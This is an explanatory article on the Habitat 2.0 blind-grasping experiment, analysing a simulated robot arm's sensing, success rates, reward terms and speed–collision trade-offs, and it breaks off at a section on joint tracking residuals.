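# Robots that pick up objects without seeing: how blind policies feel their way, and what this shows about rewards and hidden shortcuts

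## What was the blind robot asked to do, and what could it still sense?

In *Habitat 2.0*, Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick one object out of clutter, then trained another version without cameras. That version still succeeded in 78% of its test episodes.

The team found this surprising. An arm that can't see the clutter ought to run into it, and the task counts too much hard contact as a failure. But how surprising the result is depends on what the task required and how much information the robot still had without images.

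### Learning by trial and error in a simulator

Habitat 2.0 is a simulator, a program that computes how a robot, furniture and loose objects move and push against one another, and renders the pictures the robot's cameras would take. Facebook AI Research built it with several university groups to train household robots, because practice on real hardware is slow and expensive.

A robot in Habitat 2.0 acts on a policy, which is a learned rule (here a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The robot learns the policy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it attempts the task many thousands of times. At each step of an attempt, or episode, the simulator computes a reward, a number that the designers defined to rise with progress and fall with unwanted behaviour. A training algorithm then changes the network so that actions that led to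 more reward become more likely. Nobody programs the robot to reach around a bowl, so if it learns to, that is because doing so led to more reward.

Proprioception is a robot's sense of its own body. It covers the angles of the joints, sometimes their speeds, and the position of the hand, which is calculated from the angles. People use the same sense to touch their nose with their eyes closed. A sighted policy receives camera images or depth images (which record how far away the surface at each pixel is), usually together with proprioception, while a blind policy receives no images.

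Even a sighted policy works from an incomplete picture. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, set out the framework that Habitat 2.0 follows, and they use the standard mathematics of partial observation. The world has a true state, roughly the position and orientation of every object and every part of the robot. The policy never receives that state. It receives a goal $g$ and a stream of observations. Let $h_t$ stand for the history before step $t$: everything the policy has observed and every action it has taken, up to and including step $t-1$. The policy then picks its next action $a_t$ with probability

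$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

The choice of action can depend on the whole history and the goal, but never directly on the true state. In Habitat 2.0, the index $t-1$ is an actual delay. Each action depends on observations that are one step old, about 33 milliseconds, so that the program can render images and compute physics at the same time. Szot and colleagues varied this delay and found that it made little difference to success.

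A blind policy's observations leave out much of the state. Suppose two scenes differ only in whether a cracker box stands between the hand and the target. A sighted policy can receive different images from the first step, but a blind policy receives exactly the same numbers in both scenes until the arm reaches the box and its motion changes.

### One episode of the Pick task

The task is called Pick, and the robot is a simulated Fetch, a wheeled machine with a seven-joint arm and a two-fingered gripper. Each episode starts with the robot beside a piece of furniture that holds several household objects, one of which is the target. In training, the furniture was a counter, sink, table, cabinet, fridge or sofa, and the objects were nine kitchen and food items such as a bowl, a soup can and a cracker box. The base stays fixed throughout, so only the arm moves.

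Thirty times per simulated second, the following happens:

1. The policy outputs four numbers. Three of them are the desired change in the hand's position (left-right, forward-back, up-down), with a limit of 1.5 cm per step.
2. A solver works out which joint angles would put the hand there, and a controller drives the joint motors towards those angles. The motors have limited strength, so an arm that is pressing on something may fall short of the position the policy commanded.
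3. The fourth number works the gripper. A positive value is a command to grasp.

The episode succeeds if the arm returns to a set resting position with the target in the gripper. It fails if the robot grasps the wrong object, if 200 steps pass, or if the contact force on the arm and body adds up to more than 5,000 newtons over the episode.

Two hundred steps last 6.7 seconds, and a hand moving at top speed throughout would cover 3 metres. At that speed, it takes 40 steps to reach a target 60 cm away and about as many to bring it back. A policy could therefore move at less than half its top speed and still finish within the time limit.

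The force threshold leaves similar slack. The limit of 5,000 newtons applies to a running total of the force at each step. Spread evenly over 200 steps, it comes to 25 newtons a step, roughly the weight of a 2.5 kg bag. Ten steps at 500 newtons would reach the same total. Habitat's current configuration guide, *CONFIG KEYS*, also lists a separate limit on the force at any single instant, but the published rules for Pick mention only the accumulated limit. An arm can therefore touch things lightly for much of an episode and still succeed.

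The 78% is an average over three training runs, measured on 500 test episodes in apartment layouts not used in training. The kinds of furniture and the nine object types were the same as in training. The policy therefore can't have succeeded just by memorising where things stand, but it may have learned what kitchens and tables are generally like.

### What the blind policy receives, and what it lacks

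Szot and colleagues list the inputs precisely. For Pick, the ones that matter without cameras are:

- the seven joint angles of the arm;
- the position of the hand, as three coordinates;
- the target coordinates, meaning the position of the target object's centre of mass, as three more.

That makes thirteen numbers. The hand position can be calculated from the joint angles, so it is more of a convenience than a separate source of information. The robot also has a sensor for the movement of its base, but that sensor has no role here because the base does not move.

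The blind robot in this experiment is still given the target's coordinates. Subtracting the hand's position from them gives the exact direction and distance to the target. On an otherwise empty table, a crude rule like "move along that line, grasp, come back" would probably do well.

Every policy in Habitat 2.0, including the sighted ones, receives these coordinates because they are how the task's goal is specified. Batra and colleagues describe several ways to specify what a robot should do, including a picture of the desired result, a sentence, or a set of coordinates. Szot and colleagues deliberately chose coordinates, following a well-known navigation task in which the robot receives the coordinates of its destination. The simulator has therefore already located the object, which would be one of the main uses of cameras on a real household robot.

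The coordinates only describe where the target was at the start of the episode. AI Habitat, the project behind the platform, currently lists one sensor for the target's starting position and another for its present position, and the 2021 network used the starting position. If the arm knocks the target aside, the blind policy keeps steering toward the old spot, while a sighted policy at least has images that show the change.

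The blind policy has no input for the position or shape of the other objects, or for the edges, shelves and walls of the furniture. It receives the target's centre of mass but not its size or orientation, so a bowl and a soup can may produce identical inputs. The policy may still be able to narrow down the type of furniture a little, because the target coordinates include height and a sofa seat is lower than a kitchen counter. This is an inference from the set-up, which Szot and colleagues did not test.

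The robot also has no sense of touch, since Habitat 2.0 does not simulate tactile sensors. The simulator computes contact forces and uses them for the reward and the 5,000-newton rule, but the policy does not receive them as inputs. This is stricter than what "blind" sometimes means in robotics. Jeong (2026), for example, describes "blind grasping" by a multi-fingered hand that has no camera but has a force sensor in each fingertip. The Habitat arm can detect contact only through its effect on the arm's own joints.

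### The snap grasp

The final reach and grasp are much easier in Pick than in a real kitchen. When the policy commands a grasp with an empty gripper, the simulator attaches the nearest object to the gripper if it is within 15 cm of the hand. Otherwise, nothing happens. An attached object cannot slip, and the policy cannot drop it because the task disables the release command.

Fifteen centimetres is a generous distance, equal to ten steps at the movement limit and more than the width of a mug. The hand need not touch the target before the grasp, so a blind policy can get by without learning what the target feels like. It does have to make sure that the target is the nearest object. Since the policy has the coordinates, the obvious way to do that is to move the hand closer before grasping, which also brings the arm into the clutter.

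Batra and colleagues call this approach "abstracted grasping". They recommend it for work focused on perception because it keeps the geometry of a real arm but leaves out inertia and contact forces in the grasp itself. They also warn that results at different levels of abstraction are not directly comparable. Szot and colleagues say their simulator can handle physical grasping, but they left it out because they considered it a separate open research problem.

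*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) rebuilt the same household tasks with a gripper that must physically hold the object. The policy has to find a hand pose that is valid, stable and within the arm's reach, and it can drop what it picks up. The target's position is no longer enough, so the simulator also supplies its orientation. The cracker box shows the difference best, because the Fetch gripper can close on it only along its shortest side. A policy trained on all the objects in the tidying task picked up the box in 29% of episodes in the training apartments. It failed to get a grip in another 28%, and most of the remaining failures came from excessive collisions. A policy trained only on the cracker box picked it up in 72% of episodes and failed to get a grip in 2.5%.

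All of those policies had depth images and a moving base, and they ran in a different simulator, so their scores are not comparable with the 78%. But their results show that finger placement, orientation and slipping are a substantial part of picking things up, and the blind policy of 2021 did not have to deal with any of them.

Later work on the Habitat platform has varied the grasping rule. *Skill Transformer* (2023) used a suction gripper whose tip must touch the object, which would be a harder test for a blind arm. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025) kept the 15 cm snap. Both also gave the policy a signal for whether the robot is holding something. The 2021 list of inputs contains no such signal, but the rules of Pick provide almost the same information. Grasping the wrong object ends the episode. So if the policy commands a grasp with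 the hand well within 15 cm of an undisturbed target, and the episode continues, the gripper is holding the target.

### The network and its training

The sighted network has two branches. An image encoder, which is a convolutional network, condenses the camera pictures into a list of features, and a state encoder does the same for the joint angles, hand position and target coordinates. Both feed into an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries an internal state from one step to the next so that an action can depend on earlier observations as well as the latest one. After the LSTM, one small network produces the four action numbers and another estimates how much reward is still to come. Without cameras, only the state encoder provides input to the LSTM.

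The network's listed inputs do not include the robot's previous action. *VER* (2022), a follow-up on the same platform, added it. The 2021 policy could keep a record of past commands only in the LSTM's internal state. Such a record matters more for a blind arm than for a sighted one, because a joint angle indicates contact only when compared with something else, such as the angle the arm should have reached.

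Szot and colleagues trained the robot with DD-PPO, a version of the widely used PPO algorithm that spreads the work over many processes, here 64 simulators on four graphics processors. PPO makes an action more probable if the reward that followed was higher than the network's estimate and less probable if it was lower, and it limits how far each update can change these probabilities. The reward gives the robot points for moving its hand towards the target, grasping it and returning to rest, and subtracts points for contact force.

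In the sensor comparison that produced the 78%, each policy, including the sighted ones, trained for 70 million steps. That is about 27 days of simulated time and at least 350,000 attempts to pick something up.

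## How much worse is the blind policy than one that can see?

After those 70 million steps, the blind policy succeeded in 78% of its test episodes. Szot and colleagues also trained sighted policies with colour images, depth images or both. They don't state these policies' success rates, but they plot learning curves and give a few differences in the text. Depth images with proprioception worked best, beating depth and colour together by about half a percentage point and colour without depth by about 2 points, so the kind of image hardly mattered. To estimate how much having images matters at all, we have to use sighted policies' scores from other experiments in the same paper.

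### The gap in success

The closest match for the blind policy is a sighted policy from an experiment on camera placement, which used the same settings as the sensor comparison. With cameras on both the head and the arm, the sighted policy succeeded in 92% of episodes, 14 percentage points more than the blind one.

The gap is smaller in the paper's main test of generalisation, where the sighted policy trained for 100 million steps and reached 86.3% in unfamiliar apartment layouts, about 8 points above the blind policy. Szot and colleagues do not explain why the sighted policy with more training scored lower. Both gaps are too large to be luck, since the standard error of a 78% score on 500 episodes is a little under 2 points.

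| What the robot had | Success in unfamiliar layouts | Training steps | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprioception and target coordinates only (blind) | 78% | 70 million | 500 |
| Arm camera | 85% | 70 million | 500 |
| Head and arm cameras | 92% | 70 million | 500 |
| Head and arm cameras, generalisation test | 86.3% | 100 million | 600 |
| Motion planner with depth images | 72.7% | none | 600 |
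| Motion planner with exact scene geometry | 80.0% | none | 600 |

On these figures, a single camera on the arm gives only half the benefit of two cameras. The 85% is somewhat uncertain, though, because Szot and colleagues write that the arm camera alone did worst but title the same appendix "Arm cameras are most useful". One of the two is probably a mistake.

The motion planners in the last two rows are the traditional alternative to a learned policy. The ordinary version builds a 3D map from depth images, then searches for an arm movement that avoids everything on the map. The blind policy beat it by 5 points. The other version gets the exact geometry of the scene from the simulator and has perfect control of the joints, and it beat the blind policy by only 2 points.

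An arm with no information about the clutter can nearly match a planner with perfect information, partly because the planner accepts only arm poses that touch nothing, which is stricter than the task requires. Szot and colleagues broke down the planners' failures in the longer household tasks. Apart from navigation errors, the exact-geometry planner failed there only because it could not find such a pose at the target. A learned policy can use the contact that the rules of Pick allow, which accounts for some of the 78%.

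All of these scores are for familiar objects and furniture. The sighted policy dropped to 74.7% with four new objects (an apple, an orange, a mug and a sponge) and to 52.7% on new furniture. Szot and colleagues report no blind scores for either test. They attribute the drop on new objects partly to images unlike those in training, which couldn't affect a policy that receives no images. The gap between the two policies might therefore be narrower for new objects, but this is a guess.

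### How the blind policy fails

Blind policies exceeded the force threshold twice as often as sighted ones and grasped the wrong object three times as often. Szot and colleagues give only these ratios, not the underlying failure rates, so it is unclear which error caused more of the blind policies' failures.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that nearly all failures were of these two kinds, so that few episodes ran out of time. Let $f$ be the percentage of episodes in which the sighted policy exceeded the force threshold, and $w$ the percentage in which it grasped the wrong object. If the sighted policy failed in 8% of episodes and the blind policy in 22%, then

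$$f + w = 8, \qquad 2f + 3w = 22$$

which gives $f = 2$ and $w = 6$. The blind policy would then have lost 4% of episodes to excessive force and 18% to wrong objects. But if the sighted policy failed in 10% of episodes, the same equations give $f = 8$ and $w = 2$, and the blind policy would have lost 16% to force and only 6% to wrong objects. A change of 2 points in the sighted score reverses the picture. (The 86.3% score doesn't fit these ratios at all unless the sighted policy often ran out of time, which is another reason to prefer 92% as the comparison.)

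The snap grasp causes the wrong-object error. If the target is 10 cm from the hand and another object is 7 cm away, both are in range, so a grasp command picks up the nearer, wrong object and the episode ends in failure.

This can happen even when the hand is directly above the target, because the simulator measures distance to each object's centre of mass. The objects in Pick come from the YCB set, a collection of household items that robotics labs use as a standard. *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015), which introduced the set, lists the tuna can as 8.5 cm wide and 3.3 cm tall, and the cracker box as 6 by 16 by 23 cm. If the can stands against the broad side of the upright box and the hand is straight above the can, 12 cm over the counter, the can's centre is about 10 cm below the hand. The box's centre is almost level with the hand and about 7 cm to the side, so the robot picks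 up the box. The hand would have to come down to about 9 cm above the counter before the can became the nearer object.

A sighted policy can learn to go lower when there is a box beside the can. A blind policy has to act the same way whether or not the box is there, at least until the arm touches it. It could go lower every time, but that takes longer and brings the arm further into the clutter, where it risks the other kind of failure. The motion planner avoids the problem by discarding any grasp position that is closer to another object than to the target, which requires knowing where the other objects are.

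Collisions can also make the robot grasp the wrong object, because after the arm pushes the target aside, another object may be closer to the target's old coordinates.

### Time as well as success

Success rates don't show whether the blind arm moves slowly. To look into that, Szot and colleagues used success weighted by completion time (SCT), a score from research on robot navigation. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, define it for a single episode as

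$$\text{SCT} = S \cdot \frac{T}{\max(C, T)}$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $C$ is the time the robot took, and $T$ is the shortest time in which it could have reached the goal, given the obstacles and how it moves. A robot that succeeds in the shortest possible time scores 1, and one that takes twice as long scores 0.5.

Yokoyama and colleagues proposed SCT to replace a score that has the same form but uses path lengths instead of times. Because the older score doesn't measure time, a robot that pauses halfway along the shortest path still gets full marks, and so would an arm that creeps straight to the target.

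In Habitat 2.0, Szot and colleagues print the ratio upside down, as the robot's time divided by the reference time. Slower arms would then score higher, and an arm that took twice the reference time would get 200%. Their description of the results makes sense only if the reference time is divided by the robot's time, so this is presumably a misprint.

They also simplified the reference time. Instead of computing the fastest route around the obstacles, they took the time for a straight trip from the hand to the target and back at top speed:

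$$T = \frac{2d}{v_{\max}}$$

where $d$ is the starting distance from hand to target. For a target 60 cm away, $T$ is 80 steps. An arm that finishes in 100 steps scores 0.8, and an arm that uses the full 200 steps scores 0.4.

This reference can be wrong in either direction. Obstacles may force a detour, which makes the real minimum longer than $T$. But the snap grasp lets the hand stop 15 cm short of the target, so on a clear counter the 60 cm trip could take as few as 60 steps. Szot and colleagues call the reference crude and say it is unclear whether a policy could score higher than their sighted ones.

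The experiment used a simpler version of Pick. The robot always faced the same kitchen counter, with five objects in random places, one of them the target. The base's starting position varied by about half a metre and the hand's by about 5 cm. The team varied the force threshold and trained blind policies and policies with depth images for 100 million steps, with three runs of each.

The depth policies scored above 80% at every threshold. Blind policies were "significantly less efficient", and they improved as the threshold tightened. The size of the gap in efficiency appears only on a plot.

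A low SCT could mean that the policy moves slowly or that it often fails, because failures count as zero in the average. A policy that succeeds in half its episodes at full speed gets the same 50% as one that always succeeds at half speed. Success rates for the single-counter experiment would distinguish the two cases, but the text doesn't give them.

The blind arm's SCT rose under tighter thresholds, and the reason isn't obvious. If the arm relies on gentle contact, a tighter limit should make it move more gently and therefore more slowly, which should lower its SCT. The success rate may have risen by enough to outweigh any loss of speed. Szot and colleagues write that very low thresholds produced conservative policies that avoided hard collisions and succeeded more often. Another possibility is that training under a tight limit led to routes with less contact, which an arm can follow quickly.

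The force threshold changed in training as well as in testing, so each point on the plot comes from a different set of policies. The plot therefore can't show how well a policy trained with the usual 5,000-newton threshold would work under a stricter one. Testing one fixed policy under several thresholds would show that, and also how close the force in a typical successful attempt comes to the threshold.

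### Feeling its way, or missing the clutter?

Szot and colleagues explain the 78% by saying that the blind arm "feels its way" to the target, moving slowly so that its collisions stay light. They present this as a finding in the main text and as a hypothesis in the appendix. "Hypothesis" is the better word, because they don't report hand speeds, how contact force built up during an episode, or what the arm did after it touched something.

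Another explanation is that the arm learned an approach path that seldom meets clutter. This is plausible because the snap grasp works from 15 cm directly above an object's centre. For an upright soup can, which is 10.1 cm tall, that puts the hand 20 cm above the counter, higher than the top of the sugar box (17.5 cm). For the tuna can, the hand would be just under 17 cm up, which clears the soup can but not the sugar box. The cracker box, at 23 cm, would be in the way in both cases. These figures treat the hand as a point, but a real gripper's fingers and wrist need room too. Still, an arm that stayed high, moved over the target and grasped from there would touch little on an open counter, even if it never responded to contact.

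Grasping from high up would also produce wrong-object errors. When the hand is at its maximum height over a tuna can, it is closer to the centre of a neighbouring soup can (about 14 cm) than to the centre of the tuna can (about 15 cm). The blind policy's wrong-object errors rose by a larger factor than its force errors, which fits the rival explanation. But this is weak evidence, because an arm that feels its way would make the same mistake if it grasped too early.

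The fridge and the cabinet are evidence against the rival explanation, because a shelf or a top panel can block the way in from above. But they were only two of the eight places where the policy trained, counting the left and right counters separately. If the test episodes were spread evenly across all eight, the blind policy could have reached its 78% average by matching the sighted policy's 92% in the other six places and succeeding in just 36% of episodes in the fridge and cabinet.

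Both explanations are probably true to some extent, with a high path doing most of the work on open surfaces and touch mattering more in tight spaces. The published results can't show the proportions. Several measurements could:

- **Paired episodes.** Run each episode twice with the same random seed, once with the clutter and once with everything except the target removed. A blind policy's commands can differ between the two runs only after the arm has touched something, so any difference is a response to contact. If the commands rarely differ in successful episodes, the arm is mostly missing the clutter.
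- **Speed and force at every step.** An arm that feels its way should move slowly at the height of the clutter, and many of its successes should include light contact followed by a change of direction. If it mostly misses the clutter, the force should stay near zero in most successes, and there is no particular reason for it to move slowly.
- **A scripted arm.** Program an arm to move above the target, descend a fixed distance, grasp and return, whatever it touches on the way. If it succeeds in nearly 78% of the same episodes, then feeling adds little.
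- **Success by type of furniture.** A steep drop in the fridge and cabinet would suggest that the policy depends on a clear path from above.

*Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) also examines whether blind policies search in response to contact or follow a scripted pattern, in this case when fitting pegs into holes. The blind policy took a less direct path than a visual one and finished later, which the paper attributes to searching by contact. That result doesn't carry over to Pick, because the blind assembly robot has to touch the part to find the hole, whereas the Pick arm can grasp its target without touching anything first.

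Shukla and colleagues later built some of the necessary record-keeping into their version of the benchmark for Habitat's own tasks. Their software lists the events of each episode in order, such as touching the target, grasping it, dropping it or exceeding the collision limit, and then assigns the episode to exactly one type of success or failure. Labels like these would have supplied the failure rates missing from the 2021 comparison, but they would also have to include light contact with the other objects to tell the two explanations apart.

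## Why did this reward make slow movement pay?

Szot and colleagues didn't publish hand speeds, but they published the reward, so we can work out whether a blind arm would have earned more points by moving slowly. In clutter it probably would have, even though no part of the reward is based on speed. Hard contact could end an episode and lose the arm most of its points, while taking longer had no direct penalty. Taking longer probably did reduce the reward indirectly, though, by enough that moving very slowly the whole way would rarely have earned more.

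### The reward, term by term

At each step $t$, the arm receives

$$r_t = 20\,I_{\text{success}} + 5\,I_{\text{pickup}} + 20\,\Delta^{\text{target}}_t\, I_{\text{not holding}} + 20\,\Delta^{\text{rest}}_t\, I_{\text{holding}} - \min(0.001\,C_t,\ 1.0)$$

Each $I$ equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. With distances in metres, the terms are:

- 20 points, once, for success;
- 5 points, once, for picking up the object;
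- before the pickup, 20 points per metre of progress towards the target;
- after the pickup, 20 points per metre of progress towards the resting position;
- the force penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per newton of contact force $C_t$ in that step, up to a limit of 1 point.

(Szot and colleagues print "max" where this version has "min". That is almost certainly a mistake, for reasons given below.)

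The progress terms add up to the same total at any speed. If $d_t$ is the distance from hand to target after step $t$, progress in that step is $d_{t-1} - d_t$, and over $n$ steps the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} 20\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) = 20\,(d_0 - d_n)$$

The total points for distance depend only on the hand's starting and final distances, not on its route. If the hand touches a box and backs off by 5 cm, it loses 1 point, then regains it when it advances again. This helps an arm that can't see, because it can probe, retreat and try another way in, and the only drawbacks are the contact itself and the time taken.

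If the target is 0.8 m from the resting position and the arm touches nothing, it earns 16 points on the way out, 5 for the pickup, 16 on the way back and 20 for success, for a total of 57. At the top speed of 1.5 cm per step, the 1.6 m round trip takes 107 of the 200 steps allowed, so the arm could travel at 53% of that speed and still earn all 57 points.

### The threshold deters more than the penalty

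The force penalty is small compared with the other terms. An arm that accumulates the full 5,000 newtons loses at most 5 points. At top speed, each step towards the target earns 0.3 points, enough to cancel the penalty for 300 newtons of contact, roughly the weight of a 30 kg load. An arm that pushed through clutter with slightly less force than that would still gain points at every step.

The arm couldn't do so for long, because after 17 steps at 300 newtons the total force passes 5,000 and the episode ends. If this happens just before the pickup, the arm keeps its 16 points for progress but forfeits the other 41, and it forfeits all 57 if this happens at the very start. Grasping the wrong object also forfeits 41 points.

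The threshold is therefore the main deterrent, as long as the arm has a real chance of crossing it. Reducing the chance of termination by one percentage point raises the expected score by 0.41 points, as much as avoiding 410 newtons of contact. If the arm never comes near the threshold, only the penalty matters, and its effect is small. A successful trip with 1,000 newtons of total contact still scores at least 56.

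Because the penalty is limited to 1 point per step, it stops growing once the force in a step passes 1,000 newtons. One violent hit above that level is therefore penalised less than a long series of light ones with the same total force. A single blow of 4,900 newtons is penalised 1 point, while the same force spread evenly over 49 steps is penalised 4.9. The threshold does not distinguish between the two.

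When Szot and colleagues later trained Pick as one of several skills for longer household tasks, they also deducted 10 points for exceeding the threshold and 5 for picking up the wrong object or dropping an object. With those deductions, the arm scores 51 points less if it exceeds the threshold just before the pickup than if it succeeds.

### A "max" that should be a "min"

The published formula for the force penalty is $\max(0.001\,C_t,\ 1.0)$. Read literally, it deducts at least 1 point at every step, even if the arm touches nothing. The 107-step trip would score 57 − 107 = −50, and a 200-step trip would score −143.

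Under this reward, a slow arm would lose many points, but so would a successful one. An arm that ended the episode within a few steps, for instance by slamming into the counter, would lose only a few, so training would favour failing as fast as possible. Contact of less than 1,000 newtons in a step would also add no penalty. It's hard to believe that sighted policies trained this way would have reached 92%.

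The paper gives this penalty three times, twice for Pick and once for placing objects, and uses "max" each time. That shows only that the formula was copied, and a later project may have copied it too. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), which builds on the Habitat code, uses "max" in its reward for picking but "min" in its rewards for placing and navigation. There is no obvious reason for picking to have a minimum penalty while the other two have a maximum.

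The current software also suggests that the force penalty is capped. AI Habitat's documentation page for the Pick reward's settings, *RearrangePickRewardMeasurementConfig class*, lists a force penalty of 0.0001 per newton and a setting called `max_force_pen` with a value of 0.01. The name suggests that this is the largest penalty allowed. It may also explain the misprint, since someone turning the setting into a formula could easily write "max".

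Several of the current values are exactly a tenth of the 2021 ones: 2 points per metre instead of 20, 0.0001 per newton instead of 0.001, and 1 point for exceeding the force limit instead of the 10 used in the later skill training. This looks like the same reward on a smaller scale, with `max_force_pen` replacing the old 1.0. But the cap is 100 times smaller, so the current settings can't be exactly those used in 2021. None of this proves whether the 2021 reward used a cap or a minimum penalty, but the calculations here assume a cap because it fits the results and a minimum penalty does not.

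### What a delay costs

Even when there is no penalty for each step the arm takes, reinforcement learning usually discounts future reward. The algorithm multiplies a reward that is $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, so the same points count for less if they arrive later.

Szot and colleagues don't state their discount factor. OpenSkillIndex, a site that hosts a copy of the Habitat project's training settings for Pick, lists 0.99. Those settings are from a later version, with a learning rate three times the 2021 one, so the factor may have changed as well. But 0.99 is a very common choice, and it gives these values for the 0.8 m example, as seen from the start of the episode:

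| Source of points | No discount | 107 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 200 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress to the target | 16 | 12.4 | 10.1 |
| Pickup | 5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Progress back to rest | 16 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Success | 20 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Total (from unrounded values) | 57 | 29.6 | 18.4 |

Using all 200 steps lowers the value of the trip by 11 points, or 38%, even though the reward has no time term. Suppose a slow arm never fails, and a fast arm, when it fails, does so just before the pickup. Even then, taking all 200 steps beats going at full speed only if the fast arm would fail at least about two thirds of the time.

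Slowing down for only a short stretch loses much less reward. If the discount factor was 0.99, each extra step reduced the reward still to come by about 1%. A careful approach that raised the arm's chance of getting through the clutter from 80% to 90% would then be worth up to 11 extra steps. So the reward would have favoured an arm that hurried through open space and slowed down where it was likely to hit something.

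The sighted policies' results suggest that delay did reduce the value of the reward in 2021. They scored above 80% on success weighted by completion time, so they must have moved fairly close to top speed. Without discounting, a sighted arm would have received the same 57 points at little more than half that speed, with slightly lighter collisions. Discounting is the obvious explanation for why it moved faster, although other features of the training could have contributed.

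One such feature is how the software handled the time limit. According to *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, the project's version of PPO treated an episode that ran out of time the same as one that ended under the task's rules, counting no reward after the last step. An arm that was still on its way back at step 200 therefore lost the remaining reward, as did an arm that had hit something too hard. The 2022 project changed this and also added a small penalty for every step.

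Discounting also affects how close the arm should get before it grasps. The total of 57 points is for a hand that goes all the way to the target's centre, but the snap grasp works from 15 cm away. An arm that stops 15 cm short on a straight path earns 13 points of progress each way instead of 16, for a total of 51, and needs only 87 steps. Without discounting, the full trip earns 6 more points than the shorter one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it earns only 0.5 more (29.6 against 29.1). A small risk of hitting something in the last 15 cm would then make the early grasp better, while a small risk of picking up the wrong object from farther away would make it better to go closer. This fits the possibility that the blind arm often grasped from above the clutter and rarely touched it.

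### Why a slower arm hits less hard

Moving slowly helps only if it reduces contact force. With the kind of controller Habitat 2.0 uses, it generally does, both on impact and just afterwards.

At impact, the arm's motion has to go somewhere. Treat the hand as a mass $m$ moving at speed $v$, and the contact as a stiff spring with stiffness $k$. The spring compresses by a distance $x$ until it has absorbed all the kinetic energy:

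$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} k x^2$$

The peak force is then

$$F = kx = v\sqrt{mk}$$

so halving the speed halves the force. The hand's top speed works out at 0.45 m/s. With an effective mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre (both made up for the example), the peak is 64 newtons at top speed and 32 at half speed.

After impact, the arm keeps pushing. The motors push harder the further the hand is from its commanded position, up to a limit. If a cabinet wall stops the hand while the policy keeps commanding forward movement, the commanded position moves into the wall and the force builds up. The policy can't respond at once because its observations are a step old, and the contact may take several more steps to become clear from the joint angles.

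Suppose the arm takes five steps to respond, and its motors act like a spring of 2,000 newtons per metre. At top speed, the commanded position moves 1.5 cm further into the wall at each step, so the force rises from 30 newtons to 60, 90, 120 and 150, which adds up to 450 over the five steps. At half speed, the total is 225. This assumes that each command shifts the previous commanded position, as in the 2022 project. If each command instead starts from the hand's actual position, the gap between the commanded and actual positions doesn't grow, and the totals are 150 and 75, so halving the speed still halves the force.

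Moving slowly can be worse when contact lasts a long time, because the force threshold applies to a running total that grows with both the strength and the duration of contact. Suppose the arm drags along the edge of a shelf for 30 cm with a steady force of 50 newtons. At top speed this takes 20 steps and adds 1,000 newtons to the total. At half speed it takes 40 steps and adds 2,000, and the force penalty doubles from 1 point to 2. An arm that moved slowly but never responded to touch could end up with a higher force total than a fast one. Slowness is most useful to an arm that changes course soon after it touches something, which is what "feeling its way" would require.

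What the arm touches also matters. Sliding a 350 g can across a counter takes only about 2 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.5, so the arm could push the can for the entire episode and stay below a tenth of the force threshold. Walls, shelves, the counter and objects wedged against them are much more dangerous because they don't move when pushed.

### The best speed with and without sight

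A small model shows how the same reward can make a blind arm slow and a sighted arm fast. It is only an illustration, and the network doesn't calculate anything like it explicitly. Let $d$ be the length of the path through clutter, $v$ the distance the hand moves per step, $c$ the price of one step of delay, and $h$ the expected cost of collisions per unit of speed. The crossing takes $d/v$ steps, so the total cost is

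$$\text{cost}(v) = \frac{c\,d}{v} + h\,v$$

Moving faster reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative, $-cd/v^2 + h$, equals zero, which gives

$$v^* = \sqrt{\frac{c\,d}{h}}$$

If collisions reduce the reward four times as much, the best speed halves. A sighted arm can steer around obstacles, so its $h$ is small and its best speed is high. A blind arm has the same reward and the same penalty for delay, but its $h$ is larger, so its best speed is lower.

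To put numbers on this, take 30 cm of clutter. As the hand approaches the target at $\gamma = 0.99$, it has roughly 30 points still to come, so each step of delay costs about 0.3 points. Let $p$ be the probability that crossing the clutter at top speed ends the episode. The expected loss at 1.5 cm per step is then $30p$ points, which means that $h = 20p$ and

$$v^* = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 30}{20\,p}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45}{p}}$$

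For a sighted arm with a 2% chance of disaster at top speed, the best speed comes out at 4.7 cm per step. That is far above the 1.5 cm limit, so the arm should go as fast as it can. The same is true for any $p$ up to 20%. A blind arm with a 40% chance should slow to about 1.1 cm per step, and one with an 80% chance should slow to 0.75 cm. These probabilities are invented, and Szot and colleagues published nothing that could be used to estimate the real ones. If the blind arm had a good route over the clutter, its $p$ may have been below 20%, in which case it would gain nothing by slowing down in this model.

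The penalty for delay, $c$, matters as much as the risk. If $c$ were zero, the best speed would be zero for both arms, and only the 200-step limit would keep them moving.

The model's weakest assumption is that the loss from a collision rises in proportion to speed. The episode ends when contact force crosses a threshold, so a small change in speed can determine whether it ends. A contact that would total 6,000 newtons at top speed would end the episode, but at 80% of top speed it would total 4,800 and the episode would continue. Slowing down this much over 30 cm takes 5 extra steps, which loses about 1.4 points but prevents a loss of about 29. For a contact of 1,000 newtons, the same slowdown also loses 1.4 points but prevents a loss of only 0.2. An arm that knew exactly what it was about to hit should slow down just enough to stay under the threshold, or not at all, but a blind arm needs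 a safety margin because it doesn't know what it will hit.

The risk also changes during a trip. On the way in, a blind arm has no information about what lies ahead. On the way out, it can go back through space it has just passed through, although the object in its gripper now takes up extra room. If the policy learned to respond to risk as in the model, its hand should move quickly at first, slow down near the target, and speed up again after the grasp.

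## How can joint sensors alone tell a robot what it has touched?

Moving slowly through clutter helps most if the arm can detect that it has hit something and change course. Without touch sensors, it has to detect this through its joints. When the arm runs into something, it doesn't reach the position the policy commanded. The gap between a joint's commanded and actual positions is called the tracking residual.

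### A joint that lags behind its command

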